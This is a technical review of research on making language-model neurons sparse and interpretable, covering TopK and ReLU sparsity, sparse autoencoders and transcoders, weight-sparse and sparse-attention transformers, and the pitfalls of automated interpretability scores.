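| Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, sparse | Change in speed when running | Change in speed when training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
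| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

Cetin and colleagues attribute the small differences in accuracy to chance. They also describe the effect on loss as negligible, because for all but the strongest penalties it stayed within 2 per cent of the model without a penalty. But 2 per cent may not be negligible, since model builders adopted SwiGLU for a gain of about that size (2.4 per cent in Shazeer's comparison). The recommended penalty is also close to the level at which performance began to fall, with fewer than 0.5 per cent of neurons, or about 28 per layer, active.

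Even when more than 99 per cent of a layer's activations are zero, the speed gains are modest. A gated layer has three matrices, and the computer must apply one of them in full to find out which neurons are active. Attention takes as long as before. Graphics processors also handle scattered zeros badly, so the researchers had to write new low-level code to gain any speed.

An L1 penalty lets the number of active neurons vary from token to token, whereas a TopK rule fixes it. The model activated few neurons on fragments with predictable continuations, such as "doesn" or parts of web addresses, and many on informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". Even under the strongest penalty, a few tokens activated several hundred neurons. This flexibility may partly explain why such sparse models performed so well. It also means a reader would have the most neurons to examine on the most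 informative words.

Other researchers reduce these drawbacks by using sparsity or ReLUs for only part of training. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) describes a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that reached a loss of 2.755, compared with 2.758 for an ordinary model, and trained 1.35 times as fast. But its weights and activations were sparse only for the first 30,000 steps, and it then trained for another 30,000 without sparsity. This shows that sparsity can speed up training, but not that a model can stay sparse without these drawbacks.

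*Stochastic activations* (2025) uses the opposite order, starting training with SiLU, the smooth function inside SwiGLU, and switching to ReLU near the end. The resulting models are much better than those trained with ReLU throughout, which suggests that ReLU hurts performance partly by making training harder. One possible reason is that ReLU neurons, like TopK neurons, can die. The switch seems to need a lot of further training, though. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024), Yan, Xiang and colleagues replaced SiLU with ReLU in Llama models and fine-tuned them on a small dataset, and the models collapsed.

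Activations can also be made sparse after training by setting some of them to zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's critical sparsity as the largest share of zeros that lowers its performance by at most 1 per cent. Even models trained without a sparsity penalty can have some activations set to zero within this limit, including models tuned for following instructions or for reasoning. But zeroing activations leaves the weights unchanged, so a neuron that fired strongly on two unrelated things would still do so.

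All of this work measured speed, memory or performance, not readability. When Cetin and colleagues call sparsity "an interpretable lens on model behavior", they mean that the number of active neurons shows where the model does the most computation. They did not test what individual neurons respond to. Their neurons can also have negative activations, as in any ReGLU layer. Their results show that very sparse language models can perform well at moderate size, but not whether people could understand those models.

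### Sparse features in an image model

One recent project outside language modelling measured both performance and interpretability. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns images and captions into vectors and learns to give matching pairs similar vectors. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) added a ReLU after the final layer, so that no coordinate could be negative, and made the final vector 72 times longer, with 55,296 coordinates. They trained the model on 2.2 billion captioned images. On average, about 365 coordinates, or 0.66 per cent, were active at once.

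| Task | Ordinary model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, average of six tests | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Telling apart similar categories, average of six tests | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Classifying marked objects in an image | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Finding the image that matches a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Finding the caption that matches an image | 62.7% | 59.9% |

The sparse model was slightly better at classification and worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that it concentrates on the main subject of an image, while captions often mention several subjects.

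Smaller experiments, with 15 million images, tested the two changes separately. Adding the ReLU without lengthening the vector reduced accuracy. Lengthening the vector improved accuracy only when the ReLU was present. The ReLU also worked better than an L1 penalty or a TopK rule with K = 512. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because the other two methods make activations sparse from the start of training, before the model has learned much, while a ReLU lets sparsity develop gradually.

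Here, non-negativity itself hurt performance, and extra width made up for it. This is probably because CLIP must make unrelated images and captions dissimilar. As in the example of Lovász's umbrella, non-negative vectors whose similarity is zero can't share active coordinates, so the model needs many coordinates to keep thousands of subjects apart.

The researchers measured interpretability by using OpenAI's original CLIP to compare images that activate the same coordinate. On one large image collection, their average similarity was 0.549, compared with 0.485 for the collection as a whole. A sparser version scored 0.559 but performed slightly worse on most tasks.

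Sparsity may require much more additional computation in language models than in Sparse CLIP. Only Sparse CLIP's final vector is sparse and non-negative, and the many layers that produce it are ordinary. The researchers widened that vector by a factor of 72 because that was the most their processors' memory could hold. Widening every layer of a language model by that much would take far more computation.

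### Do neurons with one meaning help or hurt?

Readable neurons need extra width. Some researchers also claim that neurons with one meaning are themselves bad for a model. In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) argue that such neurons become less prominent as models grow, and that suppressing them might therefore make a small model behave more like a large one.

One score for an activation z is its squared distance from the neuron's average, divided by the neuron's variance. For example, an activation three standard deviations above average scores 9. A neuron with one meaning should stay near its average on most text and move far from it on a few inputs. In Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the larger models generally had lower scores.

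The researchers then trained three Pythia models with a penalty on the highest 2 per cent of scores in two middle layers. Average accuracy on three tests of science and everyday knowledge rose by about 2 per cent of its original value. The largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, improved from 56.4 to 57.5 per cent when the prompts contained no examples.

This is weak evidence that single-meaning neurons are harmful. Dropout, which sets units to zero at random during training, gave the medium-sized model the same gain on prompts without examples. The models also trained for only a tenth of the usual number of steps. Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to the residual stream, at the output of whole transformer blocks, where in theory individual coordinates have no special meaning.

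Yan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in response to an earlier version of this work. They used a different indirect measure, based on each neuron's input weights and bias, and found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how monosemantic its neurons are. Two larger versions of GPT-2 scored higher than a smaller one, but GPT-Neo, which is larger still, scored lower than all three.

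They then added a penalty on correlated activations to preference tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model which responses people prefer. On a task about avoiding toxic text, GPT-3.5 judged 44 per cent of a Llama 2 model's responses acceptable without the penalty and 56 per cent with it. With the newer Llama 3, the share rose only from 56 to 57 per cent, and a plain L1 penalty reached 58 per cent.

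These gains show that the penalty can improve preference tuning, but not that monosemantic neurons caused the improvement. Yan and colleagues treat low correlation as a sign that each neuron has one meaning. But in the *Training for Interpretability* experiment, a similar penalty reduced correlations while making neurons more polysemantic.

Neither team trained models whose neurons clearly differed in readability and then compared the models' abilities. The dense model and the Sparse Transformer with equal loss come closer to such a test. They predict children's stories equally well, although their AutoInterp scores are far apart. At this small scale, neurons that are easier to describe neither helped nor hurt prediction once the model had enough of them.

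## When do sparse neurons look more readable than they are?

The claim that the Sparse Transformer's neurons are easy to describe rests mainly on its AutoInterp score and a close look at 20 neurons. Both can make a neuron with several meanings look as if it has only one. Most of what researchers know about this problem comes from sparse autoencoders and ordinary models, so it is often unclear how far it applies to models trained to be sparse.

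### A clear pattern among the strongest activations

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took single coordinates of this vector and read the ten sentences with the highest values. Coordinate 221 seemed easy to interpret within each dataset, but its apparent meaning changed from one dataset to another. Its top sentences from the website Quora asked what a song means, those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels showed people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

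Two people then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both people saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one coordinate | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest along a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

A random direction, which mixes all 768 coordinates, looked as meaningful as a single coordinate. Across four collections of text, each coordinate showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

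BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences that score highest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences and the direction's apparent meaning change from one collection to another.

These coordinates are dense, can be negative, and resemble the coordinates of a residual stream, which in theory have no individual meaning. There is more reason to expect individual meaning from a neuron behind a ReLU and a TopK rule. But strong activations can mislead in sparse networks too. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows a latent (a single unit) from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP image vectors. The images that activate it most strongly show polar bears and ice, while those that activate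 it more weakly include sports and food.

This hardly affects the score they use for such latents. The score averages the similarity of every pair of images, weighted by the product of their activations, so two images with activations at a tenth of the peak get only a hundredth of the weight of two at the peak.

Korznikov and colleagues show weak as well as strong activations for the Sparse Transformer's 20 neurons, and the neurons still look fairly readable. At about a tenth of peak activation, the neuron for "made sure" also fires on "knew", and the one for "good" and "great" also fires on "fun" and on "Sure" in "Sure, I can help you". These uses are broader than the labels but not wildly unrelated to them. A stricter test would mix texts that activate these neurons with texts that activate a dense model's neurons or random directions, without telling the evaluators which is which. For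 a model trained on varied text, the test would also have to use several text collections.

### What a score of 0.866 allows

The Sparse Transformer's AutoInterp test used ten firing texts and ten silent ones for each neuron. If h is the share of firing texts that the sorting model identifies and f is the share of silent texts it wrongly marks as firing, then

score = (h + 1 − f) / 2

A description that misses three of the ten firing texts and raises no false alarms gets 17 of 20 right and scores 0.85. The Sparse Transformer's average of 0.866 could arise in very different ways. The paper doesn't report which is closest, so the figures below are calculations rather than measurements.

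| What might be wrong | Firing texts identified | Silent texts wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions are too narrow | 73% | 0% |
| Descriptions are too broad | 100% | 27% |
| 73 descriptions are perfect and 27 are useless | 87% | 13% |

In the first case, the descriptions leave about 27 per cent of the sampled firings unexplained. The unexplained share of all firings could be much higher, because the test samples texts in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires 100 times at strength 1 on "lesson" and 400 times at strength 0.1 on unrelated words. The "lesson" texts account for 100 of the 140 units of total activation, so they are about 71 per cent of the sample. A description that mentions only "lesson" scores about 0.86, although it leaves 80 per cent of the neuron's firings unexplained.

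Broad descriptions also look better in the test than they would on ordinary text, because the neuron fires on half the test texts. If a neuron fires on 1 per cent of ordinary texts, a description that matches all of them and wrongly matches 5 per cent of the rest would score 0.975 in the test. But only about one in six of the ordinary texts it matches would activate the neuron.

None of this explains the gap between the Sparse Transformer and the dense models, because all of them were given the same test. If we assume no false alarms for any model, descriptions identify 73 per cent of the sampled firings in the Sparse Transformer, 33 per cent in the dense model of equal width and 21 per cent in the dense model of equal loss. Some of the errors may also come from GPT-4o-mini rather than the neurons. The score supports the claim that sparse neurons are easier to describe more strongly than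 the claim that any one description is complete.

Reporting h and f separately would resolve much of this, and so would sampling equally from every part of a neuron's activation range, as Yang and colleagues did for MoE-X. The silent texts should also include some that fit the neuron's description, because ten random texts seldom include any and so usually miss descriptions that are too broad.

### A general unit that falls silent where a specific one fires

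Sparsity can also stop a unit from firing where its label implies it should. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One latent seems to detect words that start with S because it fires on most of them, but it doesn't fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead.

The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder can represent both the word and its first letter with one latent whose vector includes the "starts with S" direction. The reconstruction is just as good as with a separate latent for each. If the two directions are at right angles and have length 1, two latents have a total activation of 2, while a single latent with a vector of length 1 along their sum gives the same reconstruction with an activation of about 1.41. A limit on the number of active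 latents and an L1 penalty both favour the single latent.

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. It resembles the earlier example in which the sparsest code had one neuron for Korean poetry and another for all other Korean text.

They reproduced it in a toy autoencoder with four features and four latents. When the features were independent, each got its own latent. They then made the second feature, present in 5 per cent of inputs, appear only with the first, present in 25 per cent. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's vector became a combination of both features.

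In Gemma, the "short" latent does carry the information about the first letter. Its vector has only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so its contribution is about the same. Setting this latent to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent. After the "starts with S" part was removed from its vector, zeroing the latent no longer had much effect.

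Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds that had been openly released. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. An AutoInterp test would seldom detect it. If a neuron wrongly stays silent on a word that appears in one text in 1,000, the chance that the word turns up among ten random texts on which the neuron is silent is about 1 per cent.

Training a language model with a TopK rule probably creates a similar pressure. If the value vector of a "short" neuron also includes what a "starts with S" neuron would add, the second neuron doesn't need to fire, and the model can use its slot for something else. But the model is trained to predict the next token rather than to reconstruct activations, so the autoencoder results don't prove that absorption happens here too. Korznikov and colleagues mention absorption only in the dense layer they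 trained to copy a sparse one. They report no test of whether the sparse neurons themselves fail to fire on some inputs that fit their apparent meaning.

Absorption would also be less of a problem in a model trained to be sparse. In an autoencoder, absorption hides a direction that the language model uses, whereas an inactive general neuron in a sparse model is one the model isn't using for that input. Someone who traces the circuit for "short" should therefore find the neuron that the model uses instead. Absorption would still be a problem for anyone who monitors a single neuron to detect, for example, deceptive behaviour, because that neuron may be inactive in exactly the cases that have a more specific neuron.

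Researchers could check this by adapting a test from Chanin and colleagues. They would train a linear classifier to detect a property from the layer's input, list the tokens where the classifier detects it but the neuron is inactive, and remove other neurons one at a time to find which one carries the property.

### The wrong number of active units

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that an autoencoder with the wrong number of active latents learns incorrect features. In a small example of how this can happen, features A and B have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Each appears alone in 40 per cent of inputs, and both appear together in the other 20 per cent. The autoencoder has two latents but can use only one at a time.

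If only one latent can be active and the latents point exactly along A and B, the autoencoder misses one feature whenever both are present, and its average squared error is 0.20. Tilting the first latent 22.5 degrees towards B mixes the two features but lowers the error to about 0.12, because the latent represents A and B together much better and A alone only slightly worse. If two latents can be active, the exact directions give zero error, so there is no reason to tilt.

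Having the right number of active latents doesn't guarantee the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a separate study by the Sparse Transformer's first author, tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, and the other three recovered almost none.

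When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other autoencoders recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. Yet every autoencoder in this second test explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data, which would normally be considered a decent reconstruction.

TopK's relative success is mildly encouraging for the Sparse Transformer, which uses the same rule. But its K of 8 was the sparsest setting the researchers tried, and there is no evidence that children's stories have eight relevant features per token. In the models of Cetin and colleagues, the number of active neurons varied widely from word to word. A fixed limit might cause neurons to blend features on the tokens that require the most features.

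Researchers have no independent list of a language model's true features to compare its neurons with, so they can't measure this error directly, but they can check whether a neuron's meaning depends on K. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of their models, so researchers could match neurons between the models with K set to 8, 16, 32 and 64 and see which neurons keep the same meaning.

### Good scores from networks that learned nothing

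If a test of readability measures what a network has learned, an untrained network should fail it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones on which that latent fires.

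The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but random weights scored clearly lower in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because their input is already sparse. Any particular word is absent from most positions in a text, and a random network still treats each word consistently. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, nearly all zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder can still find z. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

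Latents from random networks tended to fire on only one token or a few. The researchers measured this by the entropy of a latent's activity across tokens, which is low when the latent fires on few tokens. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but in random models it stayed lower. The researchers argue that a high average score can't prove that autoencoders find more in trained models, though they don't rule it out.

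The same could happen in a model with a TopK rule. If the input to the first layer of an untrained Sparse Transformer depended only on the current word, the eight neurons whose random keys best matched that word would fire. If the stories used 3,000 different words, each of the 8,192 neurons would fire on about three of them on average, and the most common of the three would dominate the sample of firing texts. The explanation "fires on the word 'dog'" could then score quite well for a neuron that had learned nothing.

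The dense models have no TopK rule, so comparing the sparse models with them shows that sparsity raises the score, but not how much of the rise depends on training. Korznikov and colleagues report no score for an untrained sparse model. Getting one would only require running the same test on a freshly initialized copy of the architecture.

There are good reasons to expect the trained model to do better. Bricken and colleagues found that such scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In Pythia, the gap was widest in small models, and the Sparse Transformer is also small. The responses of many of its neurons also depend on more than a single token. One fires on "from" in phrases like "tired from playing", and another on "listen" where a character did not listen. The circuits are stronger evidence, because 11 neurons reproduce the model's confident prediction of "eat",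 and a random network makes no such prediction.

### Nearly random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues also tested partly random autoencoders on a trained language model. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. These correspond to a neuron's key and value. In one version, the researchers started the decoder vectors at random and kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

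On activations from Gemma 2 2B, this handicapped autoencoder averaged 0.88 on AutoInterp, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one of the same type. Random baselines also came close to trained autoencoders on other tests. In one, researchers swap latent values to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French. The baseline scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72.

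The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the encoder could learn freely and AutoInterp tests when a latent fires, which the encoder decides. A similarity of 0.8 also lets a vector turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction that was at right angles to its starting direction. By comparison, two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

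A harder test froze the encoder vectors at their random values, so the autoencoder could learn only the decoder and the firing thresholds. About 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, far fewer than expected from an autoencoder that averages 0.90. AutoInterp therefore does distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones, but a worrying number of random ones pass.

When researchers picked the single best latent for a concept, such as the topic of a news story, the frozen encoder's accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the fully trained version. The researchers point out that some of the autoencoder's 73,728 latents will match any concept by chance. The same concern applies to every search for a good unit in a very wide layer, including the search for readable synapses in the Dragon Hatchling.

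The closest equivalent for a model trained to be sparse would be to freeze its keys at random values and train everything else. If the resulting neurons scored nearly as well as the Sparse Transformer's, the score would be a poor measure of what the keys had learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested only autoencoders, and present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders.

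### Signals that are active almost everywhere

These tests all suit features that are usually absent, but some useful information is present at every token, such as the token's position in the text or how confident the model's prediction should be. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied autoencoder latents that fire very often, which many researchers had suspected were accidents of training. Some of these latents track position in the text, and others reflect parts of speech or regulate how uncertain the model's prediction is.

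These dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, as we would expect if a non-negative autoencoder has to represent a signal that can be positive or negative. For example, one neuron could represent warmth and another cold on the same temperature scale. When Sun and Stolfo removed the directions that the dense latents represent and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, few new dense latents appeared. More should have appeared if dense latents were only a by-product of training.

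A Sparse Transformer could give such a signal a neuron that fires at every token, which would permanently occupy one of the eight slots in that layer. It could also divide the signal among many neurons, for instance one for each stretch of a story. Each neuron would look readable, but the reader might never notice that they carry the same signal. Or it could keep the signal in the attention layers and the residual stream, which have no sparsity limit. In that case the AutoInterp score would not change, because it covers only MLP neurons.

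Random sampling can also hide dense neurons. Suppose four neurons in each layer fired at every token and nobody could interpret them. They would be 0.05 per cent of the neurons but half of those active at any moment. A random sample of 100 neurons would probably include none of them, and the average interpretability score would look excellent.

The released examples show a milder version of this imbalance. The neuron for "made sure" fired 182 times on the validation stories. The less consistent neuron, which fires most strongly just before a surprising object, fired 11,405 times, about 60 times as often. An average over neurons still counts the two equally.

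A model trained to be sparse may need fewer dense signals. Sun and Stolfo studied autoencoders fitted to models trained without that constraint, and they showed that such models use dense signals, but not that every model must. To test this in a sparse model, researchers could pick random tokens instead of random neurons and score every neuron active on them. They could also train a classifier to predict position or confidence from the residual stream, then check whether any MLP neurons account for that information.

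## Does built-in sparsity do better than the alternatives?

Even if a sparse model passed all of these tests, there would still be alternatives to compare it with. Researchers can learn sparse units for an existing model, make a model's weights sparse instead of its activations, or trace circuits through the neurons of an ordinary model. These approaches differ in which parts of the model they make interpretable, how closely their explanations match its actual computation, the resources they require, and the size of the models they have been tried on.

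### Learning sparse units after training

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector, such as the output of an MLP layer, from a few active latents. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, so it learns which inputs should activate each latent. A transcoder with a TopK rule computes nearly the same equation as an MLP layer in the Sparse Transformer, but it only imitates a layer that the model continues to use.

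Researchers can read all 8,192 value vectors of a Sparse Transformer layer directly from the weights, so they can check whether latents match the model's own parts. Korznikov and colleagues trained both methods on the model's middle layer and gave them the true number of neurons and the true K. For each true value vector, they found the most similar learned vector, then averaged the cosine similarities.

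The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because the test picks the best of 8,192 candidates, even random directions in 256 dimensions would typically score about 0.24. Both methods therefore did better than chance, but neither came close to the true vectors. A similarity of 0.709 is an angle of 45 degrees, and 0.465 is an angle of 62 degrees. The transcoder's average was lower on the keys, at 0.564.

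The transcoder also did better than the autoencoder with a K of 4 or 16 and with two other sparsity rules. The autoencoder never scored above 0.469. Both methods did slightly better with a K of 16 than with the true value of 8, so not knowing the right K is probably not the main difficulty.

Both methods reproduced the layer's output well, with a normalised squared error of 0.01 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the autoencoder. This error is one of the few things researchers can measure in an ordinary model, and here it would have given them reason to think that both methods had almost succeeded.

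A method can reconstruct the output well without finding the right parts. Suppose two neurons have value vectors at right angles and nearly always fire together at equal strength. A latent pointing halfway between them reproduces their joint output with one active unit instead of two, but its cosine similarity to each true vector is 0.71. A method that merged all the neurons into such pairs would score about as well as the transcoder did.

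Korznikov and colleagues think the autoencoder does worse because it can use any directions that add up to the right output, while the transcoder must also predict that output from the layer's input. They point out that the test suits the autoencoder unusually well, because an autoencoder assumes that each vector is a sparse sum of fixed directions, and in this model that is exactly true. Even so, training did not find the correct directions.

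The test may also favour transcoders. Even with a different K, a transcoder matches its input against keys and adds up values, as a Sparse Transformer layer does. Layers in most current language models are dense and gated, so a transcoder resembles them less. The test also covers only one layer of one small model, and its average counts rare neurons as much as common ones. A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 hardly affects the reconstruction error, so training does little to make either method learn it. The units that fire most often may match better than the average.

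The result is a reason to prefer transcoders to autoencoders for ordinary models, but also to trust both less. Researchers don't know how many units an ordinary model has or whether its computation is a sparse sum, so the match is probably no closer there. Absorption and the strong scores of partly random autoencoders are further reasons for doubt.

### Making the weights sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a model's own parts readable by restricting its weights, which would remove the need for an imitation of the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. A neuron in such a model reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so a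 person can follow its connections one at a time.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze the rest of the model at its average values. Circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Freezing only the circuit's own parts severely damaged performance, so the model relies on them.

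The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. Early in the model, an MLP layer produces two signals. One is positive after either kind of opening mark, and a later attention head uses it to locate that mark. The other is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, and the head copies it forward to choose the matching mark. The negative value is easy to interpret because an opening mark is either double or single. A model with non-negative activations would need two units to carry the same signal.

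These models also have sparse activations, although the title mentions only weights. Gao and colleagues applied AbsTopK at many points in the network, which keeps the values largest in magnitude, including negative ones. They usually kept a quarter of the values, a much looser limit than the Sparse Transformer's one in a thousand. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse. So the sixteenfold reduction comes from models with both sparse weights and sparse activations, and non-negativity played no part in it.

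Sparse weights also made the residual stream sparser, though no rule required it. Values in the stream are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. Kurtosis rose as they removed more weights. Activation sparsity may therefore partly result from simple connections, as well as being a way to get readable units.

The most convincing evidence that the circuits describe real computation is that Gao and colleagues used one to predict a model's mistakes. The model determined whether a list needed one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that account is right, a long list should dilute the average. When they gave the full model long nested lists, it failed to close them properly. They could also make it add an extra bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment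 before a simple list. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

But the circuits don't pass the strictest tests. One such test replaces each supposedly irrelevant part's activations with values they take on other text, instead of their average. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to satisfy. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also had other functions.

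Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Better software could reduce this, but processors handle scattered non-zero weights badly, and the researchers do not expect these models ever to become as efficient as dense ones. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

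### Reading one weight at a time

A readable circuit for one task is weak evidence that the rest of the model is readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, describes a broader test, in which researchers sampled non-zero weights from the MLP layers without choosing a task first. They set these weights to zero one at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

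The researchers scored each rule by removing the weight, then restoring it only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.001. If restoring it where the rule applies undoes 0.0008 of that increase, the rule scores 0.8 on the first measure. If restoring it everywhere else undoes only 0.0001, the rule scores 0.9 on the second, because 90% of the increase remains. The researchers took the lower score and required it to be at least 0.75. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of all tokens.

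The table gives the share of weights that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, across ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia with 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

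The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, and the sparse one has about six times as many readable weights. The middle columns make the dense models look much better than they are, because many of those models' rules worked only by chance. The abstract's figure for interpretable weights in sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent, doesn't match any column of these results.

Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a clear function that the method can't express, since its rules use only nearby tokens and can't refer to ideas such as "this phrase describes a person". In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss had a reliable rule. Even a reliable rule explains only when a weight matters, not what it contributes at that moment.

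### Making attention sparse in an existing model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, restricted attention, which the Sparse Transformer leaves alone, and started from models that other people had already trained. They gave every attention head a gate for each pair of tokens, which either lets information through or blocks it. The chance that a gate is open depends on how well the two tokens match:

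P(open) = sigmoid(q · k)

where q is the query of the token that is reading and k is the key of the token it might read from. Further training then closed as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss below a target. Whenever the loss rose above the target, the training rule gave more weight to prediction and less to closing gates. Attention weights come from a softmax and are never negative, so the result is both sparse and non-negative.

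In OLMo-7B, only 0.44 per cent of the links between tokens remained active, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In GPT-2, 0.22 per cent remained active, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. At that level, a GPT-2 head has no active links at most tokens. Draye and colleagues describe the original performance as preserved, which is nearly right, although OLMo's loss increased by 1.8 per cent.

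The circuits also became smaller. When GPT-2 continued a repeated string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90 per cent of its preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads before. Across the tasks in both models, sparse attention reduced the number of heads in a circuit by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 and the number of links between tokens by a factor of 5.4 to 97.

Sparse attention makes it easier to see where information comes from, but not what the MLP neurons do with it. To study the neurons, Draye and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2, though it is uncertain whether transcoder latents correspond to anything real in the model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse-attention model carried most of the influence of the "large" latents on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. A model could in principle combine sparse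 attention with sparse MLP neurons, which would cover both halves of a transformer block.

### Leaving the model alone

All these methods assume that an ordinary model's neurons are a poor place to look for circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier researchers reached this conclusion partly because many of them measured the output of the MLP layer, where the matrix W₂ has already mixed the neurons together and there is no privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before W₂, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

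A better way of ranking neurons closed most of the remaining gap with autoencoders. It estimates a neuron's influence by multiplying the change in its activation between two matched prompts by the output's sensitivity to that neuron. One such pair is "The athlete that the managers like", which takes "does", and "The athletes that the managers like", which takes "do". The method treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers to keep the estimate stable.

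With this method, they obtained the circuit of about 100 neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike autoencoder features, neurons are parts of the model itself, so they leave no reconstruction error to explain. The method requires no training, and they found similar results in Gemma 2 9B.

Such a circuit isn't necessarily readable. Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons that influenced its answer. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful automatically generated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, so the label fits what the group does. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer. On most of a larger set of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made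 the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

These neurons can still have other meanings. If a neuron fires on both state capitals and football scores, its circuit is readable for a question about Austin because only one of those meanings is relevant. But the reader can't assume that the neuron means the same thing in the next prompt, or predict what else would change if they switched it off. This may be good enough for explaining one answer, but someone who wants to know whether a model would ever behave in a certain way would need to know every meaning.

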